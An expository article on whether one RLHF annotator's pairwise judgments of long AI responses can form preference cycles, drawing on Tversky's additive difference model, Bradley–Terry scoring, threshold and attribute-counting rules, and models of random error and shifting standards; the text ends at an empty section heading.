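# Can one annotator's preferences go in circles? Intransitive judgments when comparing long AI responses

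## Pairwise labels and what a cycle is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns from a large body of text to continue a prompt with likely words, even if they are harmful or useless. Developers then pay people, called annotators, to compare the model's answers, and train it further on their choices. A pairwise label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator preferred.

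People who use these labels usually assume that an annotator could rank the responses from best to worst. An annotator who prefers response A to response B, B to C, and C to A cannot do this, because those preferences form a cycle. The question is whether one attentive person is likely to have such preferences when weighing the accuracy, completeness and clarity of long responses together.

### The labeling task

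*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form of RLHF in four steps. Annotators rank some of a language model's outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness. If several people judged the same outputs, the developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority. The developers then use the results to build a reward model, which can score any response, including ones no annotator saw. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it produces higher-scoring responses more often. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the labels directly, but *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) notes that they keep the same assumption about how choices relate to scores.

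*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first step, a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons collected at the chip company NVIDIA. *RightDiff* (2026) still lists it among the training sources for a new reward model. The annotator reads a prompt, often with several turns of earlier conversation, and two responses written by different language models. The responses average about 1,700 characters, somewhat under 300 words, and about 2,100 characters for programming prompts. The annotator may check facts with a search engine but may not consult a language model. The annotator then picks one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie (a seventh option rejects both responses as invalid), and writes a sentence or two of justification.

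Before reaching that verdict, the annotator also rates each response from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, difficulty of language, length, and overall helpfulness. Qualities like these, on which responses can differ, are called attributes. Under the guidelines, helpfulness matters most, followed by correctness and then clarity. Length and difficulty may decide only between responses that tie on everything else. The annotator still has to weigh the attributes to pick a winner, for example when one response gets a detail wrong but explains the rest very well.

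### Transitivity, cycles and scores

By the standard definition, given in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), a preference is transitive if preferring x to y and y to z always implies preferring x to z. A triple is three responses to the same prompt, with all three pairs compared. The three choices in a triple have eight possible combinations. Six match the six possible rankings of the responses. The other two are intransitive and form cycles, either A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse.

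This definition needs adjusting because people don't always give the same answer to the same comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and favored the same response in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and covers one kind of task, but anyone who changes their answers that often will sometimes produce three labels that form a cycle, even if their underlying preferences do not. Tversky therefore says that a person prefers x to y if they choose x more than half the time when repeatedly offered the two. A cycle among preferences defined this way is a much stronger finding than a cycle among three single labels, because inconsistent answers alone cannot explain it.

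Reward models inherit their view of preference from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. Statisticians have long used it to rank sports players from the results of their matches. It gives each response a single score, s, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

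P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. In RLHF, the reward model assigns a score to each response given its prompt, and training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

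One score per response leaves no room for a cycle. The proof takes two lines:

- If the annotator prefers A to B and B to C, then s_A > s_B and s_B > s_C.
- It follows that s_A > s_C, so P(A over C) is above one half, and the annotator cannot prefer C to A.

The argument doesn't depend on the exponential function, because any rule under which the higher-scoring response wins more than half the time has the same consequence. The converse also holds. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, some set of scores can reproduce the direction of every preference if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. They state the theorem for majorities in a group, but the algebra is the same for one person's repeated choices.

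Labels can fit the Bradley–Terry model badly without being circular, because the formula constrains the strength of each preference as well as its direction. Xing expresses this constraint in terms of log odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing one response divided by the chance of choosing the other. Under the formula, the log odds equal the score gap, and score gaps must sum to zero around any loop, because (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0. So if an annotator picks A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time, the formula implies that they pick A over C 88 percent of the time. An annotator who picks A over C only 60 percent of the time doesn't fit the formula, but their preferences still form a consistent ranking of A, then B, then C.

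Fang and colleagues observe that n responses have n(n−1)/2 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, while the model has only n−1 scores to adjust. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and 9 scores. Choices can therefore deviate from the model's formula in many ways, and most of the small deviations involve no cycle.

### Cycles in a group and cycles in one person

A circle in preference data can also arise when every annotator is consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) presents the classic case, in which three people rank three alternatives as ABC, BCA and CAB.

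| | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (ABC) | A | B | A |
| Annotator 2 (BCA) | B | B | C |
| Annotator 3 (CAB) | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

Every row except the last comes from an ordinary ranking, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6 percent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses yield a circular majority. The chance of at least one such cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows, given their assumptions about how rankings vary from person to person.

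Results of this kind don't show whether a single annotator's preferences can be circular, because they assume that each annotator is consistent. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that each person holds a strict ranking, since a person with circular preferences would be "impossible to align with". That may be a reasonable simplification for a theorem about groups, but it isn't evidence about people. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, assert the opposite just as briefly. They state without qualification that human preferences form cycles, and that this happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Their explanation doesn't involve voting and could apply to a single person.

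Writers confuse the two partly because of how they model labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the common assumption that a label from one annotator is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Under that assumption, it doesn't matter who judged which pair, so a cycle in the pooled data isn't attributed to any particular annotator. Xing, for example, finds a cyclic component, larger than sampling noise would produce, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of competing language models. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rank those models by a single score. But "cyclic component" here means that log odds fail to sum to zero around loops, which, as the 60 percent example showed, can happen without any cycle. The votes also came from many people, who were comparing models rather than three fixed responses to one prompt, so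 they cannot establish that any one voter's preferences went in a circle.

The difference also matters in practice. Developers could in principle remove a group cycle by modeling each annotator separately, because each has their own ranking. If the cycle is within one person's judgments, modeling annotators separately won't remove it, though modeling that person separately at different moments might.

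### Why ordinary datasets do not show cycles within a person

To detect a cycle in one annotator's preferences, a researcher needs that annotator's choices on all three pairs in a triple of responses. Preference datasets almost never contain these. Wang and colleagues, for example, have over 6,400 annotators and collect three to five independent verdicts on each comparison, but each prompt has only two responses, so there are no triples to judge. They use the extra verdicts to check annotators against one another. They then average the three verdicts that agree best, so the training label combines the judgments of several annotators.

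Other designs are poorly suited to detecting one annotator's cycles for different reasons. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has 10,461 pairs across 5,323 prompts. That averages just under two pairs per prompt, but a cycle among three responses needs three. Four people from a pool of 227 judged each pair, and *ResponseRank* keeps one of the four verdicts at random to imitate typical practice. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), users typed a request, received websites built by two hidden models, and picked one, so each of the 6,858 votes covers a single isolated pair.

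Collecting more responses per prompt does not help detect cycles if the annotator never compares them two at a time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a collection of over 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. Each annotator sees four responses and picks a favorite. Researchers then count the favorite as the winner of three pairs, one against each of the others; in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), 3,144 such choices become 9,432 comparisons. The three pairs from one choice cannot form a cycle, because the favorite wins all of them and the other responses are never compared with each other. In *CoVal* (2026), by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, about 1,000 participants ranked four responses to each prompt. A ranking of four implies six pairwise preferences, which must be transitive because of the answer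 format. A participant might have given cyclic preferences if shown the pairs one by one, but we cannot tell from these data.

In *Cheems*, which presents a benchmark for Chinese reward models, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring how often one annotator's preferences are intransitive, but they do not isolate it. They took five responses per prompt, divided them into five overlapping groups of three, and had annotators compare the responses within each group. Then they joined the results into a single network of preferences, searched it for loops, and merged the responses in each loop, assuming they were of similar quality. The human judgments conflicted with the resulting ranking at a rate of about 20 percent for prompts from public datasets and 22 percent for prompts from real users. Those figures are not rates of individual intransitivity, because the five groups went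 to different annotators and a loop may combine several people's opinions. Two annotators who disagree about one pair are enough to create a loop, and so is a single verdict of "equal", which the procedure records as a preference in both directions.

Cost presumably explains most of this. If annotators are consistent, the third comparison in a triple is often predictable from the other two, and the money is better spent on a new prompt. But skipping the third comparison assumes the consistency it would test, so the absence of cycles within one person's labels in these datasets is not evidence that annotators' preferences have none.

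If some annotators do have cyclic preferences, the problem is more serious than a few noisy labels. An annotator with a settled cycle among A, B and C has no best response and no true ranking for a reward model to recover. Whichever response gets the highest score, the annotator prefers one of the others. A Bradley–Terry fit will still return three scores, but any order they impose will not match the annotator's preferences.

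How to fix a cycle depends on its cause. A cycle can come from carelessness, from standards that shift from one judgment to the next, or from a way of comparing that weights attributes differently from pair to pair. Collecting more labels on the same pairs helps with carelessness, since mistakes tend to cancel out. If the cycle comes from the way of comparing, more labels only make it clearer, and the developers would have to change what they ask the annotator to do.

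## How comparing attribute by attribute can produce a cycle

An annotator could read every response carefully, apply the same standards each time, and still have preferences that form a cycle. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory cannot describe many people's economic preferences even approximately. The theory gives each option a value and has people choose the highest, so it requires transitivity. Tversky then gave a general account of how cycles could arise from the way a person compares options. His examples were job applicants, cars and gambles, but the account requires only that the options differ on several attributes, as responses do.

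### Two ways of comparing

In whole-response evaluation, the annotator forms an overall value for each response on its own, then picks the response with the higher value. The simplest version adds up the value of the response on each attribute:

u(x) = u_1(x) + u_2(x) + ... + u_n(x)

Here n is the number of attributes, and u_i(x) is the value the annotator puts on response x's level of attribute i, such as its accuracy. These preferences cannot form a cycle because each response gets one number that doesn't depend on its rival, and those numbers rank the responses. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle for the same reason. Any other formula for combining the attributes also produces a ranking, as long as it gives each response one such number. According to *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making* (Birnbaum, 2010), most popular theories of how people choose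 between gambles have this form, so they rule out cycles except those due to random error.

In attribute-by-attribute comparison, the annotator never forms an overall value. They judge how far apart the two responses are in accuracy, then how far apart they are in clarity, decide how much each difference matters, and add up the results. Tversky's formula for this is the additive difference model, in which a person chooses x over y if

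φ_1(u_1(x) − u_1(y)) + ... + φ_n(u_n(x) − u_n(y)) > 0

Each φ_i (phi) is a difference function, which converts a gap on attribute i into an amount for or against x. Tversky requires each to be increasing, so that a larger gap in x's favor counts for more. Each must also be odd, meaning φ_i(−d) = −φ_i(d). A gap then counts against one response exactly as much as it counts for the other, and the choice doesn't depend on which response the annotator calls x.

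A person who follows this model has transitive preferences on any single attribute. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2004), in *'Additive difference' models without additivity and subtractivity*, consider this one of the model's attractions, because one would expect intransitivity mainly when people combine attributes.

The two methods lead to the same choices when every difference function is linear, meaning that it multiplies the gap by a fixed weight. Adding the weighted gaps then gives the same result as adding up each response's weighted scores and subtracting one total from the other. Cycles can appear only when at least one difference function is not linear, for example, when a gap of two points counts for more or less than twice as much as a gap of one.

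Suppose three responses to one prompt have the following scores out of ten, and the annotator perceives them without error.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 5 |

Each step from A to B to C gains one point of accuracy and loses two points of clarity. An annotator who gives accuracy a fixed weight of 1.5 and clarity a weight of 1 values the responses at 18, 17.5 and 17. They prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, whichever method they use.

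### Ignoring small differences

Now suppose the annotator cares most about accuracy but ignores small differences in it. If the two accuracy scores differ by more than 1, the annotator picks the more accurate response. Otherwise, they pick the clearer one.

| Pair | Accuracy gap | Deciding attribute | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | Clarity | A |
| B and C | 1 | Clarity | B |
| A and C | 2 | Accuracy | C |

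The annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle arises because the annotator treats A and B as equally accurate, and likewise B and C, since each gap in accuracy is too small to matter. The two gaps add up to a difference between A and C that does matter.

Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Birnbaum explains "lexicographic" by comparing the rule to alphabetizing words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. "Semiorder" refers to the threshold, which lets two options count as equal when they are close.

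The rule is a sensible response to unreliable information. Tversky imagines an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience but knows that test scores are imprecise. When two applicants are within three IQ points, the employer chooses the more experienced one. An annotator who is unsure whether a one-point difference in accuracy is real has the same reason to turn to clarity. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, defend thresholds with the example of a house buyer who cares most about price. Few such buyers would give up a much better neighborhood to save a few dollars.

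Small differences can also add up without the person noticing. Tversky describes a car buyer who starts with the basic model at $2,089, adds power steering because the extra cost seems negligible, then adds a radio and power brakes, bringing the price to $2,593. The buyer approved every step but may still prefer the basic car to the fully equipped one, because the extras together are not worth $504.

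An annotator who follows the threshold rule has no stable favorite among A, B and C, so the winner depends on how the question is asked. If they compare two responses and then compare the winner with the third, the response left out of the first comparison always wins. If they start with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. Manzini and Mariotti propose a way to apply the rule to all the options at once. The annotator discards every option that falls short of another by more than the threshold on the most important attribute, then does the same with the next attribute among the remaining options. The first step eliminates A because C is two points more accurate, and then B beats C on clarity. The annotator picks B from the full set, even though they prefer A to B when they see only those two.

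Whether this method can produce a cycle depends on whether the annotator identifies ties by comparing two responses or by grading each one separately. Suppose the annotator sorts responses into accuracy bands, with scores of 6 and 7 in one band and 8 in the next. C then beats both A and B on accuracy, and A beats B on clarity, so the ranking is C, A, B. Bands also ignore some small differences, but a response stays in the same band whatever it is compared with. The NVIDIA guidelines described earlier let length and difficulty decide only between responses that tie on everything else. That instruction cannot create a cycle if a tie means equal ratings on the five-point scales, but it can if a tie means that the annotator sees no difference worth mentioning between the two responses.

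Under the threshold rule, clarity has no influence once the accuracy gap exceeds 1, so C would beat A even if C were barely readable. Birnbaum tested this implication with gambles and found that people systematically violated it. Few participants made choices compatible with any rule of this family. If cycles required such a rule, we would have little reason to expect them from annotators, who can see when a response is unreadable.

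### Using all the information

A cycle can arise even when the annotator always considers both attributes. Suppose large accuracy gaps matter disproportionately to them, so that a slightly less accurate response seems nearly as good but a much less accurate one seems untrustworthy. To represent this, let an accuracy gap count for 1.5 times its square, in favor of the more accurate response, and let a clarity gap count for its actual size.

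| Pair | Accuracy | Clarity | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 for B | 2 for A | A, by 0.5 |
| B and C | 1.5 for C | 2 for B | B, by 0.5 |
| A and C | 6 for C | 4 for A | C, by 2 |

The same cycle appears. Both gaps are twice as large between A and C as between neighbors. The clarity advantage doubles from 2 to 4, but the accuracy advantage quadruples from 1.5 to 6 and becomes the larger of the two. Any multiplier between 1 and 2 produces the cycle with these scores.

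The opposite kind of curve reverses the cycle. Suppose each additional point of accuracy difference adds less than the one before, so that an accuracy gap counts for 2.5 times its square root. B then beats A by 2.5 to 2, and C beats B by the same margin. But A beats C, because C's accuracy advantage counts for only about 3.5, while A's clarity advantage doubles to 4.

Tversky emphasized that cycles can occur even when a person takes every attribute into account. Earlier explanations had mostly assumed that people switch attention between attributes and discard information. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) observe that Tversky did not specify the difference functions that would account for actual cycles. The square and the square root here are therefore only illustrations. Using data from Tversky's gamble experiment and four replications,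 Ranyard and colleagues compared a threshold model with one compatible with weighing every difference. The second model fit better for most of the people whose choices followed a cyclic pattern.

Tversky extended the model to people who don't always choose the same way. An increasing function converts the sum of the weighted differences into a probability. With linear difference functions and the logistic function from the first section, this gives the Bradley–Terry model. The table compares the probabilities for the annotator with fixed weights and the annotator who squares accuracy gaps.

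| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights of 1.5 and 1 | 62% | 62% | 73% |
| Squared accuracy gaps | 62% | 62% | 12% |

The two annotators behave identically on the first two pairs. A Bradley–Terry model fitted only to those labels would predict that both choose A over C 73 percent of the time. For the second annotator, that prediction gets both the direction and the strength of the preference wrong, and only the third comparison, between A and C, would reveal the error.

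### Counting attributes and stopping early

A simpler shortcut is to choose the response that wins on more attributes, regardless of the size of each difference. Bockenholt and colleagues (1991) describe this as the "majority of confirming dimensions" rule. With two attributes it often ends in a tie, but with three it can produce a cycle.

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
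| A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 9 |

B beats A on completeness and clarity. C beats B on accuracy and clarity. A beats C on accuracy and completeness. So the annotator prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

This is the Condorcet paradox within one annotator, with attributes in place of voters. From best to worst, the responses rank A, C, B on accuracy, B, A, C on completeness, and C, B, A on clarity. If the annotator prefers whichever response is better on most attributes, A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, even though the ranking on each attribute is consistent.

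Birnbaum gives a parallel case with three gambles, each of which pays one of three equally likely amounts. The first pays $80, $40 or $30, the second pays $70, $60 or $20, and the third pays $90, $50 or $10. Someone who compares the highest prizes, then the middle ones, then the lowest, and prefers the gamble that wins more of these comparisons, will prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

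Bockenholt and colleagues treat the counting rule as a special case of a broader process. A person goes through the attributes in turn, adds up the differences between the options, and chooses one once the total in its favor reaches a critical value. If that value is low, the person decides after a few attributes, much as in the threshold rule, but if it is high, they consider every attribute and the process becomes ordinary addition.

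Between those extremes, stopping early can create a cycle even when the weights are fixed. Take the original A, B and C, with weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 1 for clarity, which gave a consistent ranking. Suppose the annotator checks accuracy first and stops if one response leads by 3 points. Between A and B, B leads by only 1.5 points on accuracy, so the annotator goes on to clarity and picks A. In the same way, they pick B over C. But between A and C, C leads by 3 points on accuracy, so the annotator stops and picks C. With long responses, stopping early saves effort. For example, an annotator who finds a serious factual error may not go on to compare how well the two responses explain the subject.

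### What Tversky proved

All of these cycles come from particular rules and particular scores. Tversky also proved a general theorem about which difference functions keep preferences transitive. It assumes that a person follows the additive difference model with continuous, increasing difference functions. The answer depends on how many attributes vary among the options:

- **One attribute:** preferences are always transitive.
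- **Two attributes:** preferences are transitive if and only if the two difference functions match up to a change of unit, so that φ_1(d) = φ_2(td) for some positive number t.
- **Three or more attributes:** preferences are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear.

The condition for two attributes allows curved functions as long as both have the same curve. Suppose the annotator squares both the clarity gaps and the accuracy gaps, then multiplies the squared accuracy gaps by 1.5. Because 1.5 is about 1.22 squared, this is the same as counting each point of accuracy as 1.22 points of clarity and then squaring the gaps. When one response is ahead on accuracy and the other on clarity, the larger gap also has the larger square, so squaring both gaps doesn't change which response wins. The annotator therefore chooses as if each response had a value of 1.22 times its accuracy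 plus its clarity, which gives 16.3 for A, 15.6 for B and 14.8 for C. In the earlier example, the annotator squared only the accuracy gaps, so the functions did not match.

With three attributes, using the same curve for each one no longer rules out a cycle. For example, an annotator might compare the responses from the counting example by squaring every gap and treating all three attributes alike. A is 6 points more accurate than B but 3 points worse on each of the other attributes. The squares are 36 for A and 9 + 9 = 18 for B, so A wins. Likewise, B beats C and C beats A, which is the reverse of the cycle from counting attributes. An annotator with equal linear weights would value all three responses at 18 and be indifferent.

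The proof starts by supposing that a person is indifferent between x and y and between y and z. Transitivity then requires them to be indifferent between x and z. On each attribute, the gap between x and z is the gap between x and y plus the gap between y and z. Transitivity therefore requires that if two sets of gaps each balance, they also balance when added together.

For two attributes, this makes the rate of exchange between them constant. If one point of accuracy balances two points of clarity, then two points of accuracy must balance four of clarity, and three must balance six. The same reasoning works for fractions of a point, and continuity extends it to gaps of every size. The two functions therefore differ only in the unit used to measure the gap.

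For three attributes, the result for pairs lets us choose units so that all three share one function, φ. Suppose that gaps of a and b on two attributes together balance a gap of c on the third, so that φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(c). In these units, a gap of a on the first attribute alone balances a gap of a on the third, and a gap of b on the second alone balances a gap of b on the third. Balanced sets of gaps must still balance when added, so c = a + b. Therefore φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(a + b) for all gaps, and an increasing function can satisfy this only if it is a straight line.

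If the functions fail these conditions, there are options x, y and z such that x ties with y and y ties with z, but x does not tie with z. Slightly improving two of the options turns the ties into strict preferences and completes a cycle.

The threshold and counting rules fall just outside the theorem because their difference functions have flat stretches and jumps. In *Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement*, Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002) note that strictly increasing functions rule out thresholds, but that a "weak" form of the model, whose functions may stay level, allows them. Tversky treats the threshold rule as a limiting case. The cycles in those examples don't depend on the theorem, since the arithmetic is enough to show them.

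### How much the theorem implies

Tversky's condition for three or more attributes is very demanding. Annotators judge at least accuracy, completeness and clarity, so if they follow the model and even one of their difference functions is slightly nonlinear, their preferences must contain a cycle. That cycle is guaranteed only among all the responses that could exist, with every combination of attribute levels available, so any particular triple may still be transitive.

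The annotator who squares accuracy gaps no longer has a cycle if we replace C with a response D that scores 9 for accuracy and 3 for clarity. They prefer D to both A and B, and still prefer A to B, so their preferences among these three form an ordinary ranking. *Transitivity in the small and in the large for states-additive SSB utilities* (1989) finds that the set of options also matters in a related model of choices between lotteries. In that model, transitivity forces preferences to be linear if the set is rich enough, while a sparser set allows preferences that are transitive but not linear.

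A slight bend may also produce very few cycles. With A, B and C, squaring the accuracy gap gives a cycle for any multiplier between 1 and 2. If the annotator instead raises the gap to the power 1.1, which is nearly linear, a cycle requires a multiplier between about 1.87 and 2. The theorem applies to both annotators, but the second would rarely show a cycle in practice.

Some triples cannot form a cycle under the model. Suppose A is at least as good as B on every attribute and better on one. Then A compares with C at least as well as B does on every attribute. Anyone who prefers B to C must therefore also prefer A to C, so no triple containing both A and B can form a cycle. A cycle needs trade-offs in all three pairs, which makes cycles most relevant to responses of similar overall quality with different strengths. Tversky warns that even among such responses, cycles could be very difficult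 to find for a researcher who doesn't know the shape of the difference functions.

Researchers can also use the theorem to infer cycles they haven't observed. The first section described an annotator who picks A over B and B over C 73 percent of the time each, but A over C only 60 percent of the time. Those choices contain no cycle, but Tversky shows that a person who follows the probabilistic version of the model with three or more attributes, and has no cycles anywhere, must choose A over C at least as often as they make either of the other two choices. Under those assumptions, the drop to 60 percent would imply that the annotator has cyclic preferences among some other responses. An annotator who doesn't follow the model could show the same drop without any cycles.

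### Which method people use

The theorem applies only to people who compare attribute by attribute, and whether annotators do so is a question about behavior that no proof can answer. Tversky offers several reasons why people might find this method easier, based on reflection rather than measurement:

- If one option is slightly better on every attribute, a direct comparison makes this obvious. Someone who values each option separately could miss it.
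- People can cancel differences that roughly offset each other. A house buyer who decides that one house's better style makes up for its worse location only has to ask whether the larger house is worth the extra money.
- A difference on one attribute involves a single unit. It is much simpler to judge how far apart two candidates are in intelligence than to judge the combined effect of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability.

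Tversky develops the last reason with a rough count of the judgments involved. With n attributes, valuing two options separately takes 2n judgments that relate one attribute to another. Comparing them attribute by attribute takes n of those and n easier judgments, each within a single attribute. For five attributes, this replaces five of the ten harder judgments with easier ones.

Some evidence suggests that people favor this method. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), which proposes a choice model based on such comparisons, cites eye-tracking studies in which people typically looked at two options at a time on one attribute. But where people look doesn't reveal the shape of their difference functions. Someone who compares the options on every attribute before choosing, and weights the gaps linearly, will never have cyclic preferences.

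Tversky also argued that the choice of method depends on how people see the options. They are more likely to value each option as a whole if they see one complete option at a time, and more likely to compare attribute by attribute if they see every option's level of one attribute before moving to the next. For example, he expected voters to judge candidates as wholes in a campaign where each candidate appears alone and presents a full set of views, but issue by issue in a campaign where all the candidates give their views on one issue after another.

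Tversky didn't test this prediction in the 1969 paper. *Information Displays and Decision Processes* (1993) supports the broader idea that presentation affects how people decide. It argues that people balance accuracy against effort, and that a display changes how much effort each strategy takes. This makes Tversky's prediction plausible, but it doesn't establish that one layout produces more cycles than another.

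Annotation pages match neither campaign exactly. The annotator can compare the two responses directly, but each is a continuous text that they have to read before they can judge its accuracy or clarity. Tversky's applicants came with a score for each attribute. An annotator has to work those scores out, and may well have formed an overall impression of each response by then. Instructions to rate correctness and then clarity could instead encourage comparison by attribute, if the annotator goes back and forth between the two texts for each rating. The same page could therefore lead one annotator to compare whole responses and another to compare attributes.

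## Cycles from random error and changing standards

The cycles in the previous section came from how annotators compared responses. Three labels can also form a cycle when the annotator's preferences never do. The annotator may mislabel one pair, or may label some pairs by one consistent ranking on Monday and the rest by a different one on Tuesday. To judge whether a set of labels contains systematic cycles, we need to know how many cycles these two causes would produce on their own.

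### Random error

If an annotator flips a coin for each of the three pairs in a triple, the eight possible combinations of choices are equally likely. Two of them are cycles, so on average 25 percent of triples are cyclic.

Now suppose the annotator ranks the responses A, B, C but sometimes picks the wrong one. The error rate, e, is the probability that a choice on a given pair departs from the annotator's settled preference. Assume that e is the same for every pair, and that an error on one pair makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. A cycle can then arise in two ways:

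- The annotator errs only on A and C, and so picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The probability is (1 − e)²e.
- The annotator gets A and C right but errs on the other two pairs, which gives the opposite cycle. The probability is e²(1 − e).

Adding the two gives the cycle rate:

(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)[(1 − e) + e] = e(1 − e)

An error rate of 10 percent therefore makes 9 percent of triples cyclic, and a rate of 20 percent makes 16 percent cyclic. At 50 percent the annotator is choosing at random, and the formula again gives 25 percent.

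Although the annotator has an ordinary ranking, errors produce one cycle much more often than its opposite. At an error rate of 10 percent, 8.1 percent of triples form the first cycle and only 0.9 percent form the opposite one. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, points out that errors can easily produce such an imbalance, which some researchers have treated as evidence of cyclic preferences.

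Birnbaum's list of errors includes misreading the options, misremembering them, and failing to combine the information properly, so error covers much more than clicking the wrong button. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, gives the example of a person who lifts two gold coins, of 100 and 105 grams, once each. The person has about a 20 percent chance of judging the lighter coin to be the heavier, although nobody would say the person prefers less gold.

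A mistake can cause a cycle only if it affects one comparison and not the next, as when an annotator overlooks a paragraph on one reading and notices it on another. An annotator who wrongly believes throughout all three comparisons that response A contains a factual error will rank A too low, but will still rank consistently.

### Why near-ties produce most of the cycles

Error rates are rarely equal, because close pairs are harder to judge. If the annotator ranks the responses A, B, C and each pair has its own error rate, the same reasoning gives

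cycle rate = (1 − e_AB)(1 − e_BC)e_AC + e_AB e_BC(1 − e_AC)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each error rate in this formula is the lower-scoring response's chance of winning that comparison, which shrinks as the score gap grows. The table assumes that A outscores B by the same amount as B outscores C.

| Gap between neighbors | Error rate, A–B and B–C | Error rate, A–C | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|
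| 0.2 | 45% | 40% | 24% |
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 13% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A hundred triples with gaps of 0.2 would yield about as many cycles as 5,400 triples with gaps of 3. A dataset's overall cycle rate therefore depends heavily on how many of its triples are nearly tied, and may reveal little about the annotator. A triple with only one close pair is rarely cyclic. If A and B tie exactly, both are clearly better than C, and the annotator errs 2 percent of the time on each clear pair, only 2 percent of triples are cyclic.

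Repeating the comparisons reduces cycles when the annotator has a real preference. If the annotator errs 20 percent of the time on every pair, taking the majority of three independent choices cuts the cycle rate from 16 to 9 percent, and a majority of five cuts it to 5 percent. Repetition doesn't help with exact ties, because the majority of many coin flips is as random as a single flip. If an annotator is indifferent among three responses and the form has no option for a tie, their majority choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time, however often they repeat the task.

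This makes systematic cycles harder to find. Comparing attribute by attribute is most likely to produce them when three responses are similar in overall quality, which is also when random error produces the most cycles.

### Changing standards

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) describe a student, Jim, who offers his advisor a choice of two places each time they meet. He offers each pair 30 times. She picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Jim concludes that her preferences go in a circle.

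In fact she always picks the place closer to where she has just been teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day.

| Day | Places from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library, coffee shop, alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop, alumni center, library |

On any given day she has a consistent ranking. The circle appears only when Jim combines her choices across days, as in the Condorcet paradox from the first section, with days in place of voters. Regenwetter and colleagues call this kind of account a mixture model, in which a person always holds some consistent ranking, but that ranking varies over time.

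An annotator's standards could vary in the same way. In the first triple from the previous section, C is the most accurate response, A is the clearest, and B is in between on both. An annotator who attends to accuracy one day and clarity the next ranks the responses C, B, A on the first day and A, B, C on the second. If they judge A against C on an accuracy day and the other two pairs on a clarity day, their labels form a cycle.

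Suppose each comparison has probability p of falling on a day when the annotator judges by accuracy, independently of the others. Because the clarity ranking is the exact reverse of the accuracy ranking, the cycle rate is p(1 − p), the same formula as for random error. An annotator who judges by accuracy 80 percent of the time and by clarity otherwise produces cycles in 16 percent of triples. With one label per pair, nobody could distinguish this annotator from one who always judges by accuracy and makes mistakes 20 percent of the time.

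A circular majority like the advisor's requires at least three rankings, because when an annotator alternates between two standards, the more frequent one decides the majority for every pair. The three responses used earlier to illustrate counting attributes rank ACB on accuracy, BAC on completeness and CBA on clarity. An annotator who judges by each attribute on a third of days will choose A over C, C over B, and B over A, each two-thirds of the time.

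An annotator who counts attributes has the same majority preferences as one whose standards change, but will produce the cycle in every sitting, apart from errors. The annotator with changing standards will produce a ranking whenever all three comparisons take place under the same standard. If the comparisons fall on separate days and the standard varies independently between them, a third of this annotator's triples will be cyclic, which is more than coin flipping would produce.

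### Counting cycles

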